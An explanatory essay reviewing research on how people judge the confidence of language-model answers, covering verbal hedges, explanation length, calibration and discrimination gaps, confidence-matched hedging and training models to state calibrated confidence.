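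The researchers gave each model its own answer and asked it to explain, starting with "I am", why it was not sure, somewhat sure or sure of that answer. For the short versions, they also asked for as few words as possible. For the hedge-only versions, they dropped the reasons and kept a single sentence. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long versions, depending on the model, 24 to 34 for the short ones and 9 for the hedge alone.

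One physics question was about a moving 1.5 kg cart that hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. It asked what the two carts have in common immediately afterwards: velocity (A), kinetic energy (B), mass (C) or momentum (D). GPT-3.5 correctly chose A, and its nine explanations ran roughly as follows:

| Hedge | Long | Short | Hedge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sure | The carts might not move in the same direction, but A is most likely because they stick together | The carts may have different velocities before and after; then "The correct answer is [D]." | "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." |
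| Somewhat sure | The carts stick together, so they share a velocity; momentum is conserved; "somewhat sure" again near the end | The carts are stuck together, so they move at the same speed in the same direction | "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." |
| Sure | The same argument, plus the point that different masses rule out kinetic energy and momentum | Velocity is conserved in collisions, so the carts end up with the same one | "I am sure that the answer is [A]." |

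The prompts changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. When GPT-3.5 had to explain why it was unsure, it gave reasons for doubt, and in the short version it named a different answer. The short "sure" version gives a false reason for a correct answer, because collisions conserve momentum, not velocity. A low rating for a "not sure" explanation could therefore reflect the reasons as well as the hedge, and the hedge-only sentences alone isolate the hedge's effect.

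Each participant saw a question once, in one version, and the researchers balanced the versions so that every question appeared about equally often in each. The hedge was therefore unrelated to the model's confidence or to whether the answer was right, which makes Experiment 2 a good test of how hedges affect readers. The researchers linked hedges to the model's confidence only when they analysed the data.

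### What the hedges did

People were more confident in "somewhat sure" explanations than in "not sure" ones, and more confident still in "sure" ones. The Bayes factor was above 100 for both differences in all three groups.

The Bayes factor here is the probability of the data if the average ratings differ, divided by the probability of the data if they don't. A factor of 100 means that the data are 100 times as probable if there is a difference. Steyvers and colleagues treat values from 3 to 10 as moderate evidence of a difference and values above 10 as strong evidence. Values below 1/3 count as at least moderate evidence of no difference. The factor does not measure how far a hedge moved people's ratings.

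Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people can interpret verbal cues about uncertainty appropriately. The experiment supports this for how people rank the hedges. It can't show that people attach the right probability to "somewhat sure", because the hedges were unrelated to accuracy, so no probability was correct. Participants also saw the same three hedges over 40 questions, which made the hedges easier to compare than they would be for a user who sees one "somewhat sure" in a week of plain answers.

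Participants agreed moderately about which versions deserved more confidence. The researchers averaged each person's ratings of each of the nine versions, then correlated these nine averages between every pair of people. The mean correlation was 0.55 for both multiple-choice groups and 0.34 for the trivia group. The true agreement is probably higher, because each average rests on only four or five ratings of different questions, and this noise lowers the correlation. The correlation also ignores the overall level of the ratings, so someone who rates every version 20 points higher than another person would still have a correlation of 1 with them.

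### What the extra words did

Readers were also more confident in longer answers. With the three groups combined, the Bayes factor for a difference in confidence was 25 between long and short explanations, and above 100 between short explanations and the hedge alone.

The extra text in long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the hedge alone. The Bayes factor was 0.23, which means the data are about four times as probable if there is no difference between the two conditions than if there is one.

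The wording can't explain the 0.57, because a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" contains no reasons, and its hedge was unrelated to whether A was right. Participants must have relied on the question and the answer to do slightly better than chance, perhaps because they knew a little about the subject or found some answers implausible. Adding about a hundred words of explanation did not detectably improve their performance.

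The random hedges make a small benefit from longer explanations hard to detect, because they raised and lowered ratings for right and wrong answers alike. If ratings follow a bell curve and the hedges doubled their variance, an AUC of 0.59, as in Experiment 1, would fall to about 0.56. The experiment with random hedges is therefore better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

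Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants processed the explanations shallowly and used simple cues such as length to predict accuracy. They cite similar results in social psychology and a study of peer review in which people found longer reviews more persuasive even when the information was the same.

But participants may also have read carefully and been unable to check what they read. To someone who knows no physics, the false claim that "velocity is conserved in collisions" sounds as convincing as a true explanation. If so, more careful reading would not have raised their AUC much.

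The two Bayes factors for length come from the same 179 people, so the larger factor should mean a larger effect relative to the variation between people. They therefore suggest that going from 9 words to about 30 had a stronger effect than going from about 30 to 64 or more. Readers may give the model credit for offering any reason at all, rather than for each additional word. But the results would look the same if the effect of word count leveled off, and Experiment 2 had no long explanations without reasons to distinguish the two possibilities.

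Judging how likely an answer is to be correct by its wording or length makes some sense with people, who tend to have more to say about what they know. It fails with a language model, which will write a hundred words in support of any answer if prompted.

### What number "likely" stands for

Since at least the 1980s, researchers have asked people to put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) summarise this work in *REL-A.I.* and report that each person reads such phrases consistently, but different people can read the same phrase very differently.

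Differences in how readers interpret hedges affect calibration more than discrimination. Suppose answers containing "probably" are right 70% of the time. One reader takes "probably" to mean 55%, and another takes it to mean 85%. Their average is correct, but each reader is 15 points off, and because their ratings fall in different bins, the expected calibration error for the pair is 0.15. If both readers still place "probably" above "possibly" and below "certainly", they rank the answers in the same order and have the same AUC. A developer who chooses hedges well can therefore help almost every reader see which answers to doubt, but no single phrase will lead all of them to the right probability.

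Tables of average readings hide this spread. The table Duan and colleagues used, for example, has a single value for each phrase. Tao and colleagues also object that such lists are too short to cover the ways models hedge. One list used in earlier studies of language models has only 18 phrases, such as "probably" and "about even", rated by 123 people.

Tao and colleagues built a much larger set from whole sentences. They prompted GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write hedged answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from high to completely uncertain, and sampled 10,000 of the answers. Five crowdworkers rated each answer from 0 to 100.

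The researchers then screened the ratings twice. Each batch of 100 sentences contained five extra ones that trained PhD students had already rated, and the researchers rejected a worker's whole batch if the ratings of these five were too far off. Some workers had also given 100 to refusals such as "I can't definitively answer that", although the instructions said to give them 0. The researchers identified the workers who had followed this instruction and, for each confidence level, kept only the ratings within one standard deviation of those workers' average.

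| | Collected | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 50,000 | 12,762 | 26% |
| Sentences with at least three ratings left | 10,000 | 1,622 | 16% |

These shares are low even for a strict rule. If everyone had rated like the careful workers, and the ratings followed a bell curve, about 68% of the ratings and 81% of the sentences would have been kept. Of the sentences that were kept, 988 were at the moderate level but only 64 were at the high level and 11 at the completely uncertain level, although the researchers had sampled uniformly from equal numbers at each level.

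Some of the missing ratings must have come from careless workers, since a rating of 100 for a refusal is hard to justify. Others probably came from people who read the sentence carefully and disagreed. The screening doesn't separate the two groups, so the finished dataset represents a typical reading well but is a poor measure of how much readers differ.

The typical reader's rating of a sentence is quite predictable. Tao and colleagues trained a small model to predict people's ratings, and its mean squared error on the surviving sentences was about 51, so it was typically off by about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5, which they only prompted for a rating, was typically off by about 14. Both errors would be larger for individual readers' ratings.

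### The same hedge from a different agent

The meaning of a hedge also depends on who uses it and when. REL-A.I. tested this with the rely-or-look-it-up game from the Marvin experiments. The phrases came from models released in 2022 and 2023. Each of the three experiments had 50 new participants, who played with several agents so the researchers could compare each person's choices across agents.

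In one experiment, two agents used the same moderately confident openings, such as "I believe it's", 20 times each. One agent also used 10 emphatic openings, such as "I'm certain it's", and the other used 10 doubtful ones, such as "I think it might be". Players relied on the moderate openings significantly less when they came from the agent that also used emphatic ones. "I believe it's" sounds less confident from a speaker who also says "I'm certain it's" than from one who also says "I think it might be".

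Models rarely hedge in their default answers, so a single "I believe" may lower a reader's confidence more there than it did in Experiment 2, where two thirds of the explanations expressed some doubt. If a chatbot started to hedge often, readers would interpret its hedges differently, and a table of what each phrase means to them would go out of date.

People also relied about 10% more on the agent for questions that involved calculation, even though it sounded just as confident on other subjects. They may have assumed that computers are good at arithmetic, but language models in 2024 were not reliably good at it.

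The third experiment added greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to half of one agent's replies. The greetings raised reliance by 1.7% on average, and by 0.1% to 2.9% depending on the phrase. They increased how warm the agent seemed (up 33%) much more than how competent it seemed (up 8%). Zhou and colleagues highlight a 30% difference in reliance, but that figure compares players who saw the greeting agent as more competent with players who saw it as less competent. People rely more on an agent they think is competent, so the difference is weak evidence of the greetings' effect.

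REL-A.I. measures whether players rely on an agent, not how likely they think it is to be right. A player whose estimate rises from 60% to 70% will probably rely on the agent both times, so the game can miss shifts that asking for a probability would reveal. The players also never saw a full answer, so the opening words mattered more than they would in a chat.

### Conversational tone

In a 2026 experiment, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State varied the tone of whole replies. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that 477 people believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose one prompt from a list, received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, and rated the chatbot's credibility.

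People who received a highly conversational reply found the information more credible than those who received a less conversational one, even when the claim was ridiculous. Liao and Sundar suggest that conversation weakens the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines lack human intuition and judgment. This belief works against automation bias. A reader can have both, and the tone of a reply may affect which has more influence.

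The researchers also varied what participants could do to check the reply. Some saw a small icon that warned of possible errors, some had to click a verification button to continue, some could click it if they wished, and the rest had no option to check. The icon alone had no effect on trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, which nearly half of those with a choice did. Those who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so the button may not fully explain their lower trust.

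The study used only false information, so it can't show whether tone affects how well readers tell true claims from false ones. A friendly tone might raise confidence in true and false claims by the same amount, as length appears to do. Participants also rated credibility rather than the probability that a claim was true.

Not every social cue works in this direction. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that a chatbot's politeness made people taking a difficult quiz less likely to fall for its false answers. Both results can be right, since politeness differs from a conversational style and a quiz differs from a health question. Together they make it risky to predict the effect of a particular tone from a general idea of "humanlike" chatbots.

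### Confidence in the model's answer and in one's own

Many studies ask people how confident they are in the answer they submit after seeing the model's answer. This is different from their confidence in the model's answer.

A user's confidence in the model's answer and their confidence in the answer they submit can move in opposite directions. Suppose a question has two options and a user thinks there is a 20% chance that the model chose correctly. The user then picks the other option with 80% confidence. A second user who accepts the model's answer with 80% confidence is equally confident in their submission, although the two users disagree about whether the model is right.

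The largest recent study of this second kind of confidence is *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say "I don't know". Some could also get advice from a language model. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the advice would almost always be wrong.

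Only Study 2, with 812 people, measured confidence. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for answering "I don't know."

| Study 2 | "I don't know" | Right | Confidence in own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no payment | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
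| AI available, payment | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Marcoccia and colleagues write that confidence nearly doubled when AI was available. This matches the results for paid participants, but among unpaid participants, confidence was more than two and a half times as high with AI as without it. On average, people without AI were about as confident as they were accurate, while those with AI were overconfident by more than 50 points, whether or not they were paid.

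Participants without payment asked for advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions and presumably followed it most of the time, so their confidence in their own answers was probably close to their confidence in the model's. It was also close to the roughly 75% that readers gave in the earlier experiments, although the advice here was nearly always wrong. But the researchers did not ask participants how confident they were in the model's answers, so their confidence in their own answers can't be used to calculate a calibration gap.

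With equal rewards and penalties, answering pays off on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Someone who is 74% confident should answer, so the participants with AI were acting sensibly on a mistaken belief about their chance of being right. They lost roughly 6 cents per question, compared with 1 to 3 cents for those without AI. Payment led people to ask for advice slightly less often and to get more answers right, but it did not make them much less confident.

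The other experiments tested whether the drop in "I don't know" answers depended on the set-up. In Study 3, the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question and stopped asking about confidence, in case that had encouraged guessing. The share of "I don't know" answers still fell from 41% to 8% when AI was available. In Study 4, the advice appeared without people asking for it, as it does in many search engines, and the share fell from 39% to 7%.

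The size of the overconfidence is specific to these questions. The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash because it got nearly all of them wrong, while GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered correctly except on the hardest ones. If the advice had been right, the same rise in confidence could have been justified.

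## Matching hedges to the model's confidence

In Experiment 2, participants trusted "sure" answers more than "not sure" ones, but the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right. Hedges can help readers spot wrong answers only if they vary with something related to correctness, and the model's confidence is an obvious candidate. Steyvers and colleagues therefore reanalysed the ratings to estimate how well people would judge the answers if the model's confidence determined the hedge.

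### The selection rule

The rule compares the model's confidence in an answer, $p$, with two thresholds, $\theta_1$ and the higher $\theta_2$:

$$\text{hedge}=\begin{cases}\text{"not sure"} & p\le\theta_1\\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{"sure"} & p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

To match the hedge to the model's confidence, a developer first gets the model's answer and its confidence, then looks up the corresponding hedge, and then prompts the model for an explanation containing that hedge, so the model doesn't choose the hedge itself. This requires an extra prompt for every question, which Steyvers and colleagues list as a limitation.

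The researchers chose a separate pair of thresholds for each model. These are the pairs, with the hedges they give to answers at three levels of confidence:

| Model | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Confidence 0.46 | Confidence 0.68 | Confidence 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | not sure | somewhat sure | sure |
| PaLM 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | not sure | somewhat sure | sure |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.60 | not sure | sure | sure |

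The 0.46 is the model's confidence in the toy example at the start, where a reader was almost certain that the wrong answer, C, was right. Under any of these rules, the reader would have seen "I am not sure that the answer is C".

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, the middle band is only 0.10 wide, so the rule mostly sorts answers into "sure" and "not sure". GPT-4o mini's thresholds aren't directly comparable with the other two pairs because its P(True) scores, unlike scores from the letter method, can fall below 0.25.

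To find the thresholds, the researchers tried many pairs and kept the one with the best combination of human AUC and human ECE, weighting ECE at 33% relative to AUC. The search therefore needed people's ratings and the correct answers as well as the model's confidence.

### How the simulation worked

No participant saw a set of answers whose hedges were matched to the model's confidence. In Experiment 2, an answer with a confidence of 0.30 was as likely to come with "I am sure" as an answer with a confidence of 0.95. The researchers then excluded every rating where the hedge differed from the one the matching rule would have chosen.

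Suppose GPT-3.5 has a confidence of 0.46 in an answer. One participant reads the "not sure" version and rates the answer 45%, another reads "somewhat sure" and rates it 65%, and a third reads "sure" and rates it 85%. Under the rule, the "not sure" version is the match, so only the 45% rating stays in the analysis.

This filter keeps about a third of the ratings, since each answer appeared about equally often with each hedge. For GPT-3.5, that leaves roughly 800 of the 2,400 ratings, or about 13 per participant. With so few ratings, each person's AUC is very noisy, but averaging over 60 people removes most of the noise.

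The method is sensible because it lets the researchers test any pair of thresholds without recruiting new participants. But it assumes that people would rate an answer the same way if the hedges on the other answers they saw were matched too. The researchers also prompted models for hedges and then selected ratings, rather than training a model, so the method tests less than UC Irvine implied when it announced that such tools "can be trained" to explain their answers in a way that helps users gauge uncertainty.

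### How much of each gap closed

The share closed is the improvement over default explanations divided by the original gap between people and the model.

| Model | ECE, default | ECE, matched | Calibration gap closed | AUC, default | AUC, matched | Discrimination gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 71% | 0.589 | 0.694 | 65% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 48% | 0.602 | 0.652 | 35% |
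| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | all of it | 0.593 | 0.689 | 51% |

Much of the calibration gain comes from lower ratings on doubtful answers. In the earlier preprint, ratings for "not sure" explanations averaged 52% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2, compared with 77% and 75% for default explanations. The overconfidence error roughly halved for GPT-3.5, from 0.220 to 0.107, but fell less for PaLM 2, from 0.229 to 0.168.

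The gain in AUC, by contrast, came from the filter making the hedges informative. Without the filter, the same people's ratings of the same texts had separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Their knowledge of the subjects did not change between the two analyses. With the filter, people who rated "sure" above "not sure" ranked the answers better without having to evaluate the reasons. A coloured dot showing the model's confidence next to each answer might have worked as well.

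### Better calibrated than the model

When hedges matched GPT-4o mini's confidence, readers of its answers had an ECE of 0.111, lower than the model's own 0.141. This looks odd, because the hedges conveyed only information from the model's confidence.

This happens because the rule conveys only which band an answer falls into. Readers supply the probability themselves, and theirs can be closer to the truth than the model's. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.4 in ten answers, six of them right, and 0.8 in another ten, nine of them right. Its confidence is too low by 0.2 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, so its ECE is 0.15. The rule replaces 0.4 with "not sure" and 0.8 with "sure". If readers take "not sure" to mean 55% and "sure" to mean 85%, their ECE is 0.05.

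GPT-4o mini's confidence on the trivia questions was too low, while readers tended to trust fluent answers too much, so the two errors partly cancelled. They would not cancel with an overconfident model, but thresholds fitted to people's ratings can still compensate by putting more answers in the "not sure" band.

GPT-4o mini's readers still misjudged its answers, mostly by trusting them too little. Their overconfidence error was 0.008, the same as the model's, so most of their ECE of 0.111 must be underconfidence. This is a lower ECE than with the default explanations, but ignoring good answers also harms users.

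This gap closed fully, but that is also weak evidence on its own because the original gap was small enough to be noise. The rise in AUC from 0.593 to 0.689 is the stronger result for this model.

### Rewording the default explanations

The prompts in Experiment 2 made models write new explanations, which changed the reasons as well as the tone. Experiment 3 stayed closer to the original text by having GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrite their own default explanations as if they were not sure, somewhat sure or very sure.

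For the question about the colliding carts, the "not sure" version opened with "I am not entirely sure, but I believe the answer is [A]" and then repeated the default reasoning almost word for word. The hedges varied between explanations, unlike the stock phrases in Experiment 2.

Forty people rated GPT-3.5's rewritten explanations and 41 rated PaLM 2's. The researchers applied the same kind of rule and filter.

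| Model | ECE, matched | Calibration gap closed | AUC, matched | Discrimination gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.158 | 66% | 0.678 | 55% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.195 | 70% | 0.689 | 60% |

The GPT-3.5 results are close to those of Experiment 2, and the PaLM 2 results are better. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one set of phrases or on the model inventing reasons for doubt. But this is still a simulation with thresholds chosen in the same way, so it shares the main weakness of Experiment 2.

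### Thresholds chosen on the data they were scored on

Steyvers and colleagues chose the pairs of thresholds that scored best on a set of ratings, then reported the scores on those same ratings. Some of the improvement will be luck, since the best of many pairs scores well partly by happening to suit the sample. The published thresholds are all multiples of 0.05, and if the search used steps of that size, it compared 120 pairs for each multiple-choice model.

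The researchers computed the scores for every pair to check how much the choice matters. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC was 0.649 and the average ECE was 0.203. Both are better than with default explanations, but they close about 38% and 37% of the gaps, down from 71% and 65%. The Bayes factor gave at least moderate evidence of a higher AUC for 52% of the pairs.

These averages are probably too pessimistic because they include pairs that nobody would choose, such as two thresholds near 1, which would put "not sure" on almost every answer. A developer who picked sensible thresholds in advance should get a result between the average and the best pair's. The ratings are public, so someone could test this without a new experiment by choosing thresholds on half the participants and questions and scoring them on the other half.

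The earlier preprint provides a different kind of rough check. Its version of Experiment 2 had about 40 people per model and six kinds of explanation, compared with 60 people and nine kinds in the final paper.

| Model | Version | Thresholds | ECE, matched | AUC, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Preprint | 0.55, 0.65 | 0.183 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 | Final | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Preprint | 0.80, 0.85 | 0.134 | 0.655 |
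| PaLM 2 | Final | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.225 | 0.652 |

The AUCs hardly changed, although the best thresholds for PaLM 2 were completely different. The ECE of users' confidence in its answers rose from 0.134, which was better than the model's own, to 0.225, which closes less than half the calibration gap. So the gain in discrimination seems fairly dependable, but the size of the gain in calibration depends a lot on the sample and the thresholds.

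The results of Experiment 3 may depend more on the thresholds than those of Experiment 2. In the preprint, only 17% of the pairs showed at least moderate evidence of a higher AUC in Experiment 3, compared with 41% in Experiment 2. Steyvers and colleagues suggest the share was lower because the reworded explanations had smaller effects on people's confidence.

In ordinary use, more of GPT-4o mini's answers would fall in the "sure" band than in the experiment's evenly spread selection, so a developer might want different thresholds.

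### What three hedges leave out

Model confidence can take any value up to 1, but the rule reduces it to three hedges. Some answers with different confidence therefore get the same hedge, and a reader who relies on the hedge can't tell which of them the model was more confident in.

Take a perfectly calibrated model that answers 40 questions, ten at each of four confidence levels, and apply GPT-3.5's thresholds:

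| Model confidence | Right | Wrong | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | sure |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | somewhat sure |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | not sure |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | not sure |

The 24 right answers and 16 wrong ones form 384 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's confidence scores 292 points, an AUC of 0.76. Ranking them by the hedges alone scores 282 points, an AUC of 0.73, because the answers at 0.5 and 0.3 are tied.

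The loss grows when confidence varies within every band. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidence were spread evenly from 0.25 to 1, its AUC would be about 0.77. Hedges chosen with GPT-3.5's thresholds would have an AUC of about 0.72, and those chosen with PaLM 2's would have an AUC of about 0.73.

With matched hedges, GPT-3.5's readers still had an AUC 0.057 below the model's, and the coarseness of the hedges alone could account for about 0.05 of that discrimination gap. PaLM 2's remaining gap was 0.094, of which coarseness explains perhaps 0.03, so most of it must come from how people used the hedges, for example by rating some "not sure" answers highly because the explanation sounded plausible. These are rough estimates because neither model was perfectly calibrated, and readers who know the subject can sometimes judge answers more accurately than the hedges alone would allow.

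Rounding probabilities causes similar losses. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded the probabilities in 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into categories like those of common verbal expressions, including expressions recommended to intelligence analysts. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

Using more hedges would recover some of the information about the model's confidence, but only if readers ranked them in the intended order. Since people disagree about what many phrases mean, five or six levels might add more confusion than detail. Showing the model's confidence as a number avoids this problem, and researchers have tested that separately.

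### Why participants' own answers did not improve

The answers that participants in the multiple-choice groups picked for themselves were no more accurate with the altered explanations than with the default ones.

A reader can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which answer is right. Suppose the model's answer to a four-option question has a chance $p$ of being right, and the reader knows nothing about the subject. Switching to one of the other three options at random succeeds with probability $(1-p)/3$, which is higher than $p$ only when $p$ is below 0.25. An answer with a 40% chance of being right is therefore still the reader's best choice, even though it is probably wrong.

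A reader with some knowledge has a little more room. If $k$ is the chance of finding the right option when the model is wrong, switching pays when $(1-p)k>p$, or

$$p<\frac{k}{1+k}$$

When participants rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one about 54% of the time. At that rate, switching improves the odds of being right only if the original answer has less than a 35% chance of being right. Few answers in the question set had confidence that low, so even perfect calibration would rarely have changed the best choice.

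An older experiment produced the same result with a different kind of model. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people used a well-calibrated classifier to help them predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Those who saw its confidence, given as a frequency such as "correct 8 times out of 10", switched to its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, so their trust followed its reliability more closely.

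Their final predictions were no more accurate. People alone were right 65% of the time and the classifier 75%, and the cases that were hard for the classifier were also hard for people. When the classifier's confidence was low, people's own judgement was no better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that calibrated trust would help more if people and the model made different mistakes, though they did not test this.

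Good calibration can also fail to affect decisions because people don't take a probability at face value. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, 2025) showed people rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the forecasting model lowered its expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but this alone did not bring decisions closer to the forecasts.

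What worked was adjusting the calibrated numbers for the way people perceive them. The adjustment reverses a formula from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks, in which $p$ is the stated probability and $w(p)$ is how probable the event feels:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With the value Nizri and colleagues used for Americans, $\gamma=0.71$, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%, so a forecaster who wants to convey 79% would have to say 90%. The Irvine team's choice of thresholds based on people's ratings serves a similar purpose, because it picks hedges by their effect on readers.

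### When it pays to know which answers are doubtful

Readers benefit more when they can do something other than pick another option. In the example, 24 of the 40 answers are right. Suppose a user has time to look up 20 of them and always finds the correct answer.

| What the user does | Right answers out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 24 |
| Looks up 20 at random | 32 on average |
| Looks up the 20 marked "not sure" | 36 |

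With the hedges, the user spends the same effort on the answers that need it most. The calculation is the same if the user sends the 20 answers to an expert.

Declining to answer can also raise a user's score. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, accepting all 40 gives 24 − 16 = 8 points. Declining the "not sure" ones gives 16 − 4 = 12. Declining the "somewhat sure" ones as well lowers the total to 8, because those answers were more often right than wrong. To decide which bands to decline, a user has to know roughly how reliable each one is, which requires calibration as well as discrimination.

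The Irvine participants had to choose an option for every question without looking anything up, so the null result on accuracy is weak evidence about settings where people can check answers. Tao and colleagues cite two user studies in which reliable expressions of uncertainty could raise accuracy on a task.

Showing uncertainty doesn't guarantee that people will check, though. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a large experiment from 2026, compared several ways of displaying it. It found that marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, while marking uncertainty at the level of relations within an answer led them to click fewer links and search the web less. They also said they relied on the AI more. Some users apparently treated the uncertainty display as a substitute for checking. The word "sure" could likewise discourage users from checking answers in the top confidence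 band, some of which will be wrong.

### Learning what the hedges mean

In real use, hedges matched to the model's confidence would be informative about each answer, and people could learn this. Participants in Experiment 2 could not learn it because the hedges were random and there was no feedback.

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested how well people learn from a confidence signal. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched moving dots for a second, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, and the AI's stated confidence in that judgement. They said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence could help. The AI's confidence was reasonably calibrated for one group, too high for another, too low for a third and reversed for a fourth, where high confidence meant that the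 AI was probably wrong.

| Confidence shown | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for confidence that was too high or too low almost perfectly. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation that translates the stated confidence $c$ into the accuracy a person perceives, $v$:

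$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's baseline trust and $w$ is how strongly they respond to differences in confidence. At the start, the average $b$ was about 0.6, so when the AI reported 50% confidence, people expected it to be right about 65% of the time. In the group whose AI was overconfident, $b$ fell to −1.9 by the end, so people expected the same answers to be right only about 13% of the time. They were right to adjust, because answers with a stated confidence of 50% were almost always wrong in that group.

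This is encouraging for matched hedging. If readers can learn for themselves what confidence level each hedge conveys, the thresholds don't have to be exactly right, and some of the calibration gap might close with practice. The order of the hedges matters more than the thresholds. In the reversed group, 44% of participants never got well above chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The rule keeps the order people expect, but GPT-4o did not always follow that order when it chose its own hedges.

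But real users would learn much more slowly. An ideal observer could have judged the AI's answers with 97% accuracy, which corresponds to an AUC above 0.99, while the Irvine models' confidence had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Because that signal is so weak, many "sure" answers are wrong and many "not sure" ones are right, so users learn little from a single outcome. Users also seldom find out immediately whether a chatbot was correct, and sometimes never find out. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder without immediate feedback. Their experiment was a single session of about nine minutes.

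### Getting used to the hedges

Users could also stop noticing hedges that appear too often. If the model's confidence were spread evenly across questions, GPT-3.5's thresholds would put "I am not sure" at the start of about half of all answers.

The best evidence on this comes from computer security. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's response to a security warning weakened by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. Attention recovered after a period without warnings, and changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline.

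A similar decline could affect the general disclaimers under chatbot answers. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that these often appear regardless of the topic or the model's confidence, so users may come to treat them as background text. Some may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more. Since the disclaimer is the same for right and wrong answers, a user who ignores it loses little information.

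Matched hedges differ from answer to answer, which gives users a reason to keep reading them. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) suggests something similar to reduce alarm fatigue, inserting disclaimers only when error rates are particularly high. A good model would need the "not sure" hedge less often on an ordinary mix of questions than in the experiments, and a rarer hedge should keep more of its effect. Developers could also leave "sure" answers plain, since readers already take plain statements as confident.

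Varying the wording might also help, but a hedge has to mean roughly the same thing each time for people to learn from it. In Experiment 3, more varied hedges worked about as well as fixed ones, which suggests that this conflict is manageable. But participants read only 40 answers each, too few to show how people would respond after months of use. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk warnings for chatbot users, likewise concludes that longer field trials are needed to find out whether people keep paying attention once the novelty wears off.

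## Trained hedging and displayed confidence in tests with users

The gains from matched hedging came from a simulation. In practice, a model has to produce the confidence signal and readers have to use it. Researchers have made progress on both, but mostly in separate studies. They have trained models to state better-calibrated confidence without testing the result on people, and when they tested confidence signals on people, they usually assigned the signals at random.

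### Training a model to state its confidence

A model that has learned to write "Confidence: 60%" after its answer doesn't need the extra prompt that matched hedging requires. Training it is difficult because nobody knows the true chance that a single answer is right, so the model has no correct number to copy.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the problem by scoring the stated number against the outcome. The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:". At that point the researchers read the token probabilities of the numbers 0 to 100 and rescale them to add up to one, as in the letter method. This gives a probability $q_c$ for each confidence $c$ that the model could state, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They then check the answer, set $y$ to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and compute the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

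$$L=\sum_{c}q_c\,(c-y)^2$$

This is the Brier score averaged over all the numbers the model might have written. After a wrong answer, training lowers the probability of high numbers, and after a right answer it lowers the probability of low ones. Over many answers with the same chance $\eta$ of being right, the average cost of stating $c$ is

$$(c-\eta)^2+\eta(1-\eta)$$

The second term is the same whatever the model writes, so the number closest to $\eta$ gives the lowest average penalty. If six in ten answers of a given kind are right, writing 60 gives an average penalty of 0.24, and writing 90 gives 0.33.

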